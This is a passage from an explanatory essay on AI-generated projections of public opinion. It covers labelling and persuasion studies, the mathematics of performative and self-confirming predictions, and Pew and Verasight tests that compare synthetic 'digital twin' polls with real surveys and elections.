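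Familiarity with the subject may explain some of the variation. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint, tested AI search results on ranked-choice voting, which many people know little about. Results slanted for or against it strongly affected participants' attitudes, but the effect was weaker among people who had come across the system before.

A simulated minipublic might also influence readers by letting them watch simulated citizens change each other's minds. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed participants' liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. Jan Leike's proposal would let users read the simulated citizens' debates. Those debates could persuade a reader even if no real minipublic would have reached the same conclusion.

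### Does an AI label reduce persuasion?

Labels have done little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive, though labelling is an obvious safeguard for projections. In July 2024, for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

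Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale after people read the messages. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, with a 95% range from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't missed it. Older people, however, responded less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

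Even so, a label may matter more for a percentage than for an argument. A reader can judge an argument for paying athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, but the value of 58% as evidence depends entirely on the method that produced it. The wording of the label also matters, because readers could take "AI-generated" to mean that an AI analysed a survey of real residents. Only a plain statement that no residents answered would correct that impression.

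People with a low opinion of AI may still be influenced by its projections. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people are less willing to join a deliberation that uses AI and expect it to be of lower quality. But Gallegos and colleagues point to research in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably match how persuasive the messages were. Surveys that ask people whether they would trust an AI projection may therefore poorly predict whether it would change their views.

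### Hearing what a minipublic concluded

The nearest human equivalent of a projection of reflective opinion is a report of what a minipublic concluded. A reader of such a report learns that people who knew as little as she does came to a particular view once they knew more, which is a reason to expect that she might do the same. She doesn't learn whether her neighbours agree with her now.

Boulianne (2017), in *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, ran two survey experiments, in 2013 and 2014, each with 400 members of the public reached by random telephone dialling. Telling people about a minipublic affected their support for some policies but not others. In both years, it also increased their political efficacy, the sense that ordinary people can understand and influence politics. If Boulianne divided each sample evenly between those told about the minipublic and those not told, differences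 in support of less than about ten percentage points would have been hard to detect.

Oregon made this kind of report part of its elections. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a roughly random panel of voters spends four or five days on a ballot measure, hears both campaigns and neutral experts, and writes a one-page guide, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) covers thirteen experiments with these reviews and describes how distributing the findings of a minipublic like this panel can improve the electorate's knowledge of a policy.

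Knowing more doesn't always change how people vote, and voters don't automatically defer to a panel. In 2021, Már and Gastil reported survey experiments in three American states in which respondents were, on average, unsure about minipublics or leaned towards distrusting them. People of colour trusted them more than white people did, and poorer people more than richer people. Már and Gastil also say the evidence that minipublics affect the wider public is inconsistent.

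A projection would have some of these effects only if it gave readers the same material. The Oregon guide contains facts that a panel heard from witnesses and chose to pass on, and a voter can learn from it even if she doesn't care what the panel thought. A simulated panel has no witness testimony unless someone supplies it. Its reasons may still be correct, but if they change a reader's mind, she has responded to an argument, and the statement that 70% of simulated citizens found it convincing may have had no further effect on her.

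Readers may also object to the panel itself. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people in which involving a minipublic made a decision seem considerably more legitimate, but even minor biases in its membership substantially reduced this gain. The designers of a simulated panel can match the city's population exactly by age, income and district. It is unknown whether that would satisfy people who care about representation when the panel has no members.

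### The Habermas Machine and what followed

In *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published an early large test of whether AI-written statements of a group's opinion could change its members' views. People in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the Habermas Machine, a system built on language models, drafted a statement intended to capture their common ground. The group members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views were often closer together afterwards than before.

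The participants had already given their opinions, so the statement summarised those opinions rather than projecting them. They had also spent time thinking about the question and responding to criticism, either of which could have changed their minds. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) later examined some of these elements more closely by having people reflect with an AI before discussing a policy with others. The gap between the most extreme opinions in each group then narrowed by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions, while opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three.

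Newer systems need less input from the people they represent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then uses them to write opinions on new topics, sometimes without the user knowing that the discussion exists. These opinions are small projections. A weekly email shows the user one of the agent's recent actions so that she can correct any misrepresentation. If she didn't already have an opinion on the subject, she might adopt the one written in her name.

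*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the missing one, measuring changes of view in a similar system. Its 746 American participants divided an AI safety budget between four priorities before and after each of three procedures. In one, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for the participant's preferences among four agents representing invented people, while another agent wrote the group's budget. In another, the participant joined the four agents directly. Participants' own allocations changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they took part directly, a statistically significant difference.

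People changed their answers nearly as much when an agent took their place. But no group answered twice without going through a procedure, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. The averages also show how far people moved, but not whether they moved towards the group's budget. Nobody told participants that the American public wanted this budget, which is how a projection would present it.

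Two further experiments measured other reactions to public opinion presented with the help of AI. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants voted on a policy, then saw a simulated decision that always went against them and profiles of other people, arranged so that most took the opposite side. The researchers measured trust in the decision and willingness to abide by it. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people used an AI tool called VoicesView to explore comments that residents had made at council meetings. The share who agreed that such commenters raise issues they themselves care about rose from 49% to 62%. The AI's presentation of real opinions seems to have changed how people saw others, but it is hard to be sure without a comparison group.

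### The missing experiment

The experiment could use the road charge or any other proposal that few participants have considered. Researchers would assign people at random to one of these groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| No figure | A neutral description of the charge |
| Poll | The description, and the percentage of residents who supported the charge in a survey |
| AI projection | The description, and the percentage that an AI simulation projects would support it, with a statement that no residents took part |
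| Minipublic | The description, and the percentage of randomly selected residents who supported it after several days of study |
| Projected minipublic | The description, and the percentage that an AI simulation projects would support it after such study |
| AI recommendation | The description, and an AI's conclusion that the charge is a good idea or a bad one |

The researchers would set the percentages at random to 20% or 80% and disclose this at the end, as Rothschild and Malhotra did with their figures. Half the participants in each group would also read a short list of reasons, worded the same whatever the source.

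The main outcome would be each person's own support for the charge, rated privately from 0 to 100 before and after reading, with unrelated questions in between. For each source, researchers would compare people who saw 80% with people who saw 20% to measure how much the reported figure changes support. They would also ask participants to estimate how many residents support the charge, and repeat the questions two weeks later to see whether any change lasts.

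If the AI label halved a slope of 0.135, an experiment comparing only the poll and the AI projection would need about 8,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an unfamiliar question produced a slope of 0.31 and the label halved that, about 1,500 people would be enough. Both estimates assume that answers vary as much as they did in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment. Using people's earlier answers in the analysis would reduce the number needed.

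If the poll and the AI projection had similar slopes, the research on ordinary polls would apply fairly directly to projections, and disclosing the simulation would do little to protect readers. If only the AI projection had a slope near zero, that would mean clear labels work, and the main danger would come from projections whose labels are dropped before they reach readers, as happened with Heartland Forward's in Axios. A larger slope for the AI projection would suggest that people consider AI a better judge of public opinion than a pollster, while a negative slope would mean that they react against the projection.

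If the projected minipublic moved people more than the ordinary AI projection did, readers would be responding to the claim about what people would think after reflection, which is the hardest part of a projection to check. If the list of reasons moved people equally in every group and the percentages had no further effect, the reasons alone would be persuading people, and a newspaper could produce the same effect without mentioning public opinion.

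Participants might also revise their estimates of their neighbours' views without changing their own views. That would rule out an immediate bandwagon effect, but those who now believed they were in the minority might still stop voicing their opinions.

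## Can a published projection be accurate if people react to it?

In a second hypothetical city, 40% of residents would support a road charge if nobody published a projection, but residents believe that only 30% would. A firm estimates support correctly and publishes 40%. Residents learn that the charge is more popular than they thought, and support rises to 45%, so the projection is now five points too low. If the firm had foreseen this and published 45%, residents would have reacted more strongly to the higher figure, and support would have risen to 47.5%.

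*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts an argument the economist Oskar Morgenstern made in 1928, when many of his colleagues hoped that new statistical methods would let them forecast the economy. He argued that theory and statistics alone could not make this possible, because a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought the same difficulty applied to predictions about society in general. Unlike an eclipse, prices and opinions can change when people respond to a forecast of them.

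Researchers now use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that affects the outcome it predicts, and for the branch of machine learning that studies it.

### A figure that stays correct after publication

In 1954, two papers replied to Morgenstern mathematically. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied bandwagon and underdog effects in election forecasts. Both concluded that a forecaster can, in principle, find a figure that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

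Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public predictions, which can change them. To describe the effect of a public prediction, they used what is now known as a response function, the rule that gives actual support, y, for each level of support, p, that a firm might publish:

y = R(p)

In the second city, the rule is:

y = 40 + 0.5 × (p − 30)

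Support starts at 40% and moves half a point for each point by which the published figure differs from what people believed. If the firm publishes 50%, support becomes 50%. The 50% figure is a self-confirming projection, a published figure that equals the opinion it produces. Mathematicians call it a fixed point of R.

Such a figure always exists if R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. With a single percentage, the proof takes four steps:

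1. Support cannot fall below 0%, so if the firm publishes 0%, actual support is at least as high as the published figure.
2. Support cannot exceed 100%, so if the firm publishes 100%, actual support is no higher than the published figure.
3. The gap between actual and published support, R(p) − p, is therefore zero or positive at one end of the scale and zero or negative at the other.
4. A continuous quantity cannot get from positive to negative without passing through zero, which is the intermediate value theorem. Where the gap is zero, the projection is correct.

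The theorem shows that a correct figure exists, but not that the firm will find it by repeatedly adjusting its figure. Adjusting works in the second city, where the sequence 40, 45, 47.5 approaches 50. But suppose that residents elsewhere react strongly against what they read. Support is 40% when the firm publishes 40%, and it falls by 1.5 points for each point the published figure is above 40% and rises by 1.5 points for each point below. If the firm first publishes 42%, support is 37%. If it then publishes 37%, support rises to 44.5%, and if it publishes that, support drops to 33.25%. The errors keep growing, although 40% would have been correct.

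Critics have also questioned whether the mathematics suits the subject. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's proof rests more on assumptions about society than on mathematics. John Barrow of the University of Sussex objected in a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education that the fixed-point theorem does not apply to discrete choices. A resident either supports the charge or doesn't, so support in a real city changes one person at a time.

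This objection is weaker where people only ever follow the majority, so that a higher published figure never lowers support. Let p be the highest figure that actual support would at least match if published. If publishing p produced support above p, the firm could publish that higher figure instead. Support would at least match it, since raising the figure never lowers support, so p would not be the highest such figure. Publishing p must therefore produce support of exactly p, however many jumps R has.

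Jumps in support can make a correct projection impossible if people react against the majority. If the news that the charge has a majority provokes its opponents, support might be 55% after any published figure up to 50% and 45% after any higher one, so no published figure would be correct. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a different limit in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating prediction.

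Even when a correct figure exists, the firm needs to know R to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the prediction, because the correct figure depends on their level of belief. Suppose the firm publishes 50% in the second city, but residents give it only half the weight the firm expected. The slope is then 0.25 and support reaches only 45%, so the projection is five points too high. The correct figure would have been about 43%.

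### More than one figure can come true

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one self-confirming projection, but there may be several. Suppose that in a third city:

- support is 30% after any published figure up to 40%
- between published figures of 40% and 60%, support rises in a straight line from 30% to 70%
- support is 70% after any published figure above 60%

People in this city may be reluctant to back a charge that looks unpopular and equally reluctant to oppose one that looks popular. Support would then be 30% if the firm publishes 30%, and 70% if it publishes 70%. A published figure of 50% would also be accurate, since it lies halfway up the line.

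The 50% figure is unstable. Suppose the firm publishes 51% by mistake, then publishes the result of an accurate survey each month. Support rises to 52%, 54%, 58%, 66% and finally 70%. If the firm starts at 49% instead, support falls to 48%, 46%, 42%, 34% and finally 30%. A two-point difference in the first published figure, which is within the margin of error of most polls, leads to a lasting forty-point difference in support.

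The figures of 30% and 70% are both stable and perfectly accurate, so the firm could choose either outcome and its projection would still match a later survey. That match wouldn't show which figure the firm should have published, or whether support would have been at either level without a projection. R doesn't show this either, because it gives only the support that follows each published figure.

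Palacio-Vera's model helps explain when this could happen. He divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. A bank run is a typical case with only trackers, since depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and a traffic jam is a typical case with only hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. In that case, a firm that did not know what residents thought could still publish a figure that came true.

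Opinion on a policy is unlikely to be that easy to influence. For R to have two self-confirming figures, it must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between them. The average slope in Rothschild and Malhotra's poll experiment was 0.135, and their estimate for people who began undecided was 0.31. The slope could still be much steeper over a short range, perhaps around 50%, where a policy gains or loses its majority. But the gap between two self-confirming figures equals the change in support between them. If support rises by only about eight points in total, as it did in that experiment, the two figures could be at most about eight points apart, far less than the third city's gap of forty. The response might be much steeper if a projection changed policy as well as people's beliefs about their neighbours.

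### One error and a repeated error

AI projections are cheap enough to publish every month, so a firm's errors could accumulate. To see how, take a city where 40% support the charge and people correctly believe that 40% do. If the response slope is b, then:

y = 40 + b × (p − 40)

The only self-confirming projection here is 40%, as long as b is not exactly 1. Suppose the firm publishes 60% by mistake. With a slope of 0.135, support rises to 42.7%. If each later projection accurately reports support at the time, the firm next publishes 42.7%, and support falls to 40.4%. It then publishes 40.4%, and support falls to about 40%. The error has almost disappeared after two corrections.

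A firm whose method always overestimates support by 20 points has a different effect. It publishes 60% and support becomes 42.7%. It then adds 20 points to that figure and publishes 62.7%, which keeps support up. The shift stops growing when it equals the effect of the figure that the firm publishes:

shift = b × (shift + error)

Solving this gives the lasting shift:

shift = b × error ÷ (1 − b)

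An error of 20 points produces a lasting shift of about 3.1 points if the slope is 0.135, and 20 points if the slope is 0.5.

| Round | Accurate after the first error, b = 0.135 | +20 error every round, b = 0.135 | +20 error every round, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 published, 42.7 support | 60 published, 42.7 support | 60 published, 50 support |
| 2 | 42.7 published, 40.4 support | 62.7 published, 43.1 support | 70 published, 55 support |
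| 3 | 40.4 published, 40.0 support | 63.1 published, 43.1 support | 75 published, 57.5 support |
| Eventually | 40 published, 40 support | 63.1 published, 43.1 support | 80 published, 60 support |

At the lower slope, repetition adds less than half a point to the effect of a single error. At the higher slope, it doubles the effect, and 60% of the city ends up supporting the charge when 40% would otherwise have done so. An accurate survey would still show that the firm's projection was 20 points too high, but not that the projections had raised support by 20 points.

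Ordinary polls have some protection against repeating an error because each one starts with new interviews. In *Multi-agent simulation of voter's behaviour* (2021), polls covered 10% of a simulated electorate, and when one poll put the candidates in a different order, the next often counterbalanced it. The simulated voters followed rules the researchers wrote, so this is weak evidence about real voters. But random sampling errors are equally likely to go in either direction, whereas a synthetic poll may repeat the same mistake as long as the firm uses the same model.

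The calculation also assumes that people return to their original opinions. The formula keeps the starting point at 40%, so a resident who supported the charge only because it looked popular stops supporting it once it no longer does. People may instead keep their new opinions and find new reasons for them. If they do, and if their beliefs about their neighbours catch up with actual support before each new projection, an accurate projection of 42.7% would leave support at 42.7%, and the effect of the first error would never wear off. An error of 20 points in every round would add 2.7 points each time, so the charge would have majority support after four rounds even with the lower slope. Rothschild and Malhotra took only one measurement, so we can't tell from their study which assumption is closer to the truth.

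### Retraining, and what it converges to

Companies that use predictive models usually deal with changing data by retraining, or refitting the model to data collected since they last deployed it. This is reasonable when the changes have nothing to do with the model, but under performative prediction the model causes some of them.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a theorem from the field's founding paper, published in 2020 by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. It states when retraining settles on a stable model. This depends on three quantities, two of which concern the loss, the measure of error that the model is trained to minimise.

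- **Sensitivity (ε)** is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is how sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting.
- **Smoothness (β)** is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and therefore the next correction to the model.

If ε is smaller than γ ÷ β, repeated retraining approaches a single resting point, and each round leaves at most εβ ÷ γ of the remaining distance. For a firm that publishes one percentage and minimises squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of the response slope, so the slope must lie between −1 and 1. With a slope of 0.135, each round leaves 13.5% of the distance, so the single error of 20 points in the table shrank to 2.7 and then to 0.4. In the third city, where the slope reaches 2, retraining can end at 30% or 70% depending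 on where it starts.

The resting point is performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. For a single published percentage, this is the same as a self-confirming projection, and it may differ from the opinion people would have held without the projection. In the second city, where 40% supported the charge but people believed that 30% did, a firm that began with the correct projection of 40% would move to 50% through retraining. With a slope of 0.135, it would stop at 41.6%. Each retraining would make the projection more accurate but move it further from the opinion residents would have held without it.

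At a stable point, the firm sees nothing in its data that would lead it to change its model, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. But a different model would have produced different data, and it might have had a lower loss on those data. If each model is judged on the data it would produce, the one with the lowest loss is called performatively optimal. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that a firm can check stability by examining the model it already uses, but to check optimality it must know how every other model would have performed. A firm in the third city that had settled at 30% could find out what a projection close to 70% would lead to only by publishing one.

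### Learning and steering

The projection with the lowest average loss can be inaccurate about the public as a whole. Take the city where 40% support the charge and people know it, with a slope of 0.5. Suppose a client wants to predict each resident's answer and scores the firm by the squared difference between its published probability and the answer, counting support as 1 and opposition as 0. If the firm publishes 40%, support stays at 40% and the average loss is 0.24. If it publishes 0%, support falls to 20%. The firm is then wrong about the 20% who still support the charge and right about everyone else, so its average loss is 0.20.

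By this score, 0% is the best projection the firm could publish, even though it is 20 points too low. It scores well because publishing it makes the public more one-sided, and a one-sided public is easier to predict. The projection isn't stable, because the firm would have reason to raise it to 20% as soon as it saw the data.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of getting a low loss:

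loss after publication = loss on existing opinion + change in loss caused by publication

Reducing the first part of the loss is learning, which means finding out what is already true. Reducing the second is steering, which means changing the data so that the model predicts it better. The 0% projection has a loss of 0.40 when measured against the opinions residents held beforehand, compared with 0.24 for the 40% projection. Publishing the 0% projection then lowers its loss by 0.20. In the original road-charge example, where the loss is simply the gap between projected and actual support, the projection was off by 12 points before publication, and steering reduced the error by 6 points, leaving 6.

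A prediction can steer an outcome without anyone intending it to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a high chance of death, which leads doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A high-risk prediction leads to preventive care, the patient stays well, and the prediction looks wrong.

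How much a firm could gain by steering depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.135, the optimal projection in the same city is about 38%. Publishing it instead of 40% would reduce the loss by only about a tenth of one percent, and the projection would be two points off the figure that most readers care about. If people respond as weakly as they did in the poll experiments, systematic mistakes are a more serious concern than the incentive to steer.

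### Calibrated, and no use

The 1954 papers showed that correct public predictions exist but didn't give an efficient way to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives one that works even when R has jumps. His standard of correctness is calibration, which means, for example, that among all the cases to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. He also allows for a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups, such as older residents or car owners.

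The method makes a long series of forecasts and learns from the outcomes. One of the algorithms Perdomo uses, called K29, works roughly as follows:

1. It records the gap between each past forecast and what happened.
2. For a new case, it considers possible forecasts from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to gaps from similar cases with similar forecasts.
3. It looks for a forecast at which the weighted gaps cancel out. If past outcomes were still higher than forecast when it considers 1, it forecasts 1. If they were no higher than forecast when it considers 0, it forecasts 0.
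4. After many rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the earlier rounds at random for each new case and uses the rule from that round.

Choosing the forecast at random deals with jumps in support. In the city where support was 55% after any figure up to 50% and 45% after any higher one, a forecaster could publish 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The average forecast and average support would then both be about 50%. But each forecast would still be about five points off, so the random choice would help little if the city got only one forecast.

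Perdomo then shows that a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In his example, the chance of a yes-or-no event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, which is no better than treating each case as a coin toss. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, and always forecasting 100% would make it happen 99% of the time, so either would have an average squared error of 0.01.

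If the forecasts were about opinion, the first forecaster would leave a city evenly split and describe the split correctly. The other two would produce near-unanimity, for or against the charge, and would predict almost every resident's answer. Perdomo argues that calibration leads to stability, not optimality. He also notes that an observer who saw only the calibrated forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was just very accurate.

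The example is deliberately extreme because it requires public opinion to follow the forecast almost point for point. It proves that calibration does not guarantee useful predictions, but it is not evidence that real projections behave this way. The 0% and 100% forecasts are best only if the sole aim is to predict people's answers, so the example does not show that near-unanimity is desirable.

### Where public opinion fits the models badly

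These results treat R as a fixed rule that a forecaster could learn by trying different figures. But a city gets only one projection at a time, and by the next month there may have been a traffic accident, a rise in fares or an election. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes how the same public signal can make supporters join the winning side, make them complacent or mobilise their opponents. It argues that when a favourite loses, observational data cannot distinguish the forecaster's mistake from the effect of the forecast, because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast.

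Experiments can partly measure how people react to a projection by giving different people different figures, as Rothschild and Malhotra did. But their participants read the figures on their own. When a whole city reads the same projection, residents also react to each other, so the overall response could be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate reactions. Other projections may also draw some of their attention.

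The basic machine learning model also leaves out history. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, though extensions allow for history. In public opinion, history determines whether an early error fades or lasts, as the repeated projections showed.

The models also differ in who reacts to each prediction. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered one central forecast that everyone could see, which fits a newspaper's projection of support for a road charge. Performative prediction usually involves a separate prediction for each person, which affects that person. This is closer to a digital twin that shows its owner a prediction of what she would think.

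The most serious mismatch is that retraining and calibration both require someone to observe what happened after each prediction, which may not happen with projections of opinion. A firm that projects survey answers can check them by running the survey, but the appeal of a synthetic poll is that it makes the survey seem unnecessary. A firm that retrains only on letters and posts will mistake silence for agreement. If the projection concerns what residents would think after weeks of deliberation, there is no outcome to observe unless the city convenes a minipublic. Without one, a firm whose projections were always 20 points too high would have no data showing the error.

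## Which way would today's AI projections push opinion?

Which way a projection pushes support for the road charge depends on how the published figure compares with what residents already believed about each other's support. A projection that overestimates support therefore won't necessarily increase it.

Suppose that 40% of residents support the charge, most people assume that 60% do, and a synthetic poll reports 50%. The poll is ten points too high, but readers learn from it that the charge is less popular than they thought, so support would tend to fall. With a slope of 0.135, it would fall by about 1.4 points, whereas an accurate figure of 40% would have lowered it by 2.7. The poll's effect relative to publishing nothing therefore depends on people's earlier beliefs, which surveys rarely measure. Most of the calculations below instead compare the poll's effect with that of the correct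 figure, and this difference depends only on the poll's error.

Systematic errors therefore matter more than random ones, whose pushes go in different directions and partly cancel out over many questions and months.

### What Pew found

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Pew's trial, published on 30 September. Digital twins run on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 missed the real percentages by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions in three surveys. The error was over 15 points on about 28% of the questions. It was 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, compared with 12.4 for the public as a whole.

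Pew Research Center gave each twin the age, income, religious attendance and 2022 and 2024 votes of the person it represented, along with that person's 71 answers from the earlier survey on political outlook. It also added observations about the person that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote in the role of a social scientist. Each twin answered one question at a time and could see its previous answers.

Even so, the twins' answers were far more uniform than people's. According to Pew Research Center, 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of people. All of the twins answered that China's influence in the world has been growing, compared with 62% of people. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents.

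The twins also rarely expressed uncertainty. When an opinion question offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, although Pew Research Center had instructed the twins that it was realistic not to know about some topics. On 13 factual questions, the twins answered correctly about 80% of the time and people about half the time. About 98% of twins answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people.

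### What one wrong figure could do

Canada is a convenient test case because the real and synthetic figures both fall within the range that Rothschild and Malhotra used in their experiment. In Pew Research Center's survey, 23% of Americans said that Canada has been getting weaker in recent years, compared with 77% of the twins.

0.135 × (77 − 23) ≈ 7.3

If readers saw the synthetic figure instead of the real one, the share who think Canada is getting weaker might be about 7 points higher. The average error of 12 points would produce a difference of 1.6. This calculation makes several assumptions:

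- Readers believe the figure as much as Rothschild and Malhotra's participants believed theirs, even if they know that nobody was interviewed.
- Everyone sees it. If one American in ten did, the national difference would be 0.7 points.
- The alternative is the correct figure. If people had assumed that half the public thought Canada was getting weaker, publishing 77% would raise the share by 3.6 points compared with publishing nothing, and publishing 23% would lower it by the same amount.
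- A slope measured on votes for policies also applies to a judgement about another country. People may defer to others more on such a question. With the slope of 0.31 for undecided people, the difference would be about 17 points.

The same calculation for other questions shows how much the push could vary.

| Statement | People who agree | Twins who agree | Implied difference in opinion at a slope of 0.135 |
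|---|---|---|---|
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% | +7.8 points |
| China benefits more from trade with the US | 42% | 98% | +7.6 points |
| Canada has been getting weaker | 23% | 77% | +7.3 points |
| China has been getting stronger | 62% | 100% | +5.1 points |
| Approve of US strikes against Iran | 36% | 48% | +1.6 points |
| Immigration officers may cover their faces at work | 38% | 17% | −2.8 points |

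The largest numbers are the least trustworthy, because nobody in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment saw a figure above 80%, and a reader who sees that 100% of the public agrees about anything may well conclude that the figure is wrong. A projection that is off by 12 points looks like an ordinary poll result, so readers don't have that reason to doubt it.

### When opinion has moved

Some of the errors occur because opinion changed after the model's training data ends. Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans approved of Donald Trump's performance as president in January 2026 and 34% in April. Approval among the twins was 46% both times, close to the 47% Pew measured at the start of his second term. Nearly all of the error came from Republican twins. In April, 88% of them approved, compared with 69% of real Republicans.

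A newspaper that relied on these twins would have reported that nothing had changed. This would push opinion towards the past, because readers who might have learned that other people were changing their minds would have read that they weren't. Many readers' impressions may be equally out of date, in which case the synthetic figure wouldn't change their opinions, but it would still replace a poll that could have corrected those impressions.

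On new subjects, the twins made errors in both directions. They overestimated approval of the strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026, with 93% of Republican twins in favour compared with 67% of real Republicans. But only 35% of Republican twins accepted face coverings for immigration officers, about half the real share. Exaggerated party loyalty could explain the first error but not the second. The average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that Pew Research Center had asked before, so the newness of a subject doesn't fully explain the errors either.

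Simulations do not always favour Trump. The polling company Verasight tested several models in 2025, and even the best overstated disapproval of him, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Anyone who concluded from that test that synthetic polls are too hostile to Trump would have corrected Pew's results in the wrong direction.

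### A test on elections

Most tests compare a model with surveys or elections that its training data may have covered. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* avoids this problem by freezing its forecasts five weeks before the vote. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the test's outcome was public and the company couldn't influence it.

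The researchers drew 1,000 simulated voters for each of 14 competitive states from a statistical model of the population they had adjusted to the 2024 results. They had GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimate how each would vote. The table compares the results with polling averages from the same day, using preliminary election returns.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
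| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The synthetic forecasts did slightly worse than the polls, but 14 races is a small sample. A shared lean towards Republicans accounts for nearly half of the synthetic forecasts' squared error (5.7² ÷ 8.3² ≈ 0.47) and about a third of the polls' (3.8² ÷ 6.4² ≈ 0.35). Both methods therefore had a systematic error, and the simulation's was larger. This may be because the simulated population reflected the 2024 electorate, which chose Trump. Pew's twins, whose profiles included their 2024 votes, were also too favourable to him.

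Today's AI projections would probably shift opinion only slightly. A voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so a lean of 5.7 points in the projected margin is about 2.9 points of vote share. If each point of projected support shifts actual support by 0.135 points, that lean would change vote share by about 0.4 points. This could decide a very close race, if voters react to election polls as Rothschild and Malhotra's participants reacted to figures on policy.

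### The best results so far

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. The poll came within 2.1 points of Verasight's human survey on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. Errors this small in a published figure would push opinion by about 0.3 points. On newer questions the error reached 12.8 points, and using larger models or combining several didn't help. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites earlier tests with a similar pattern, in which errors were up to four points on frequently asked political questions and averaged about ten points for subgroups.

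These successes are on questions that pollsters ask constantly, so a newspaper has little need for a projection. A projection's error on the road charge is probably closer to 12 points than to 2.

Asking a model to estimate a group's answers directly may work better than simulating people one at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 84 questions from a large 2022 survey and 20 combinations of race, gender and ideology. For each question and group, the model estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer, and separately answered twenty times as a member of the group. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The simulated individuals' answers were much too alike, while the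 direct estimates were slightly more spread out than people's real answers.

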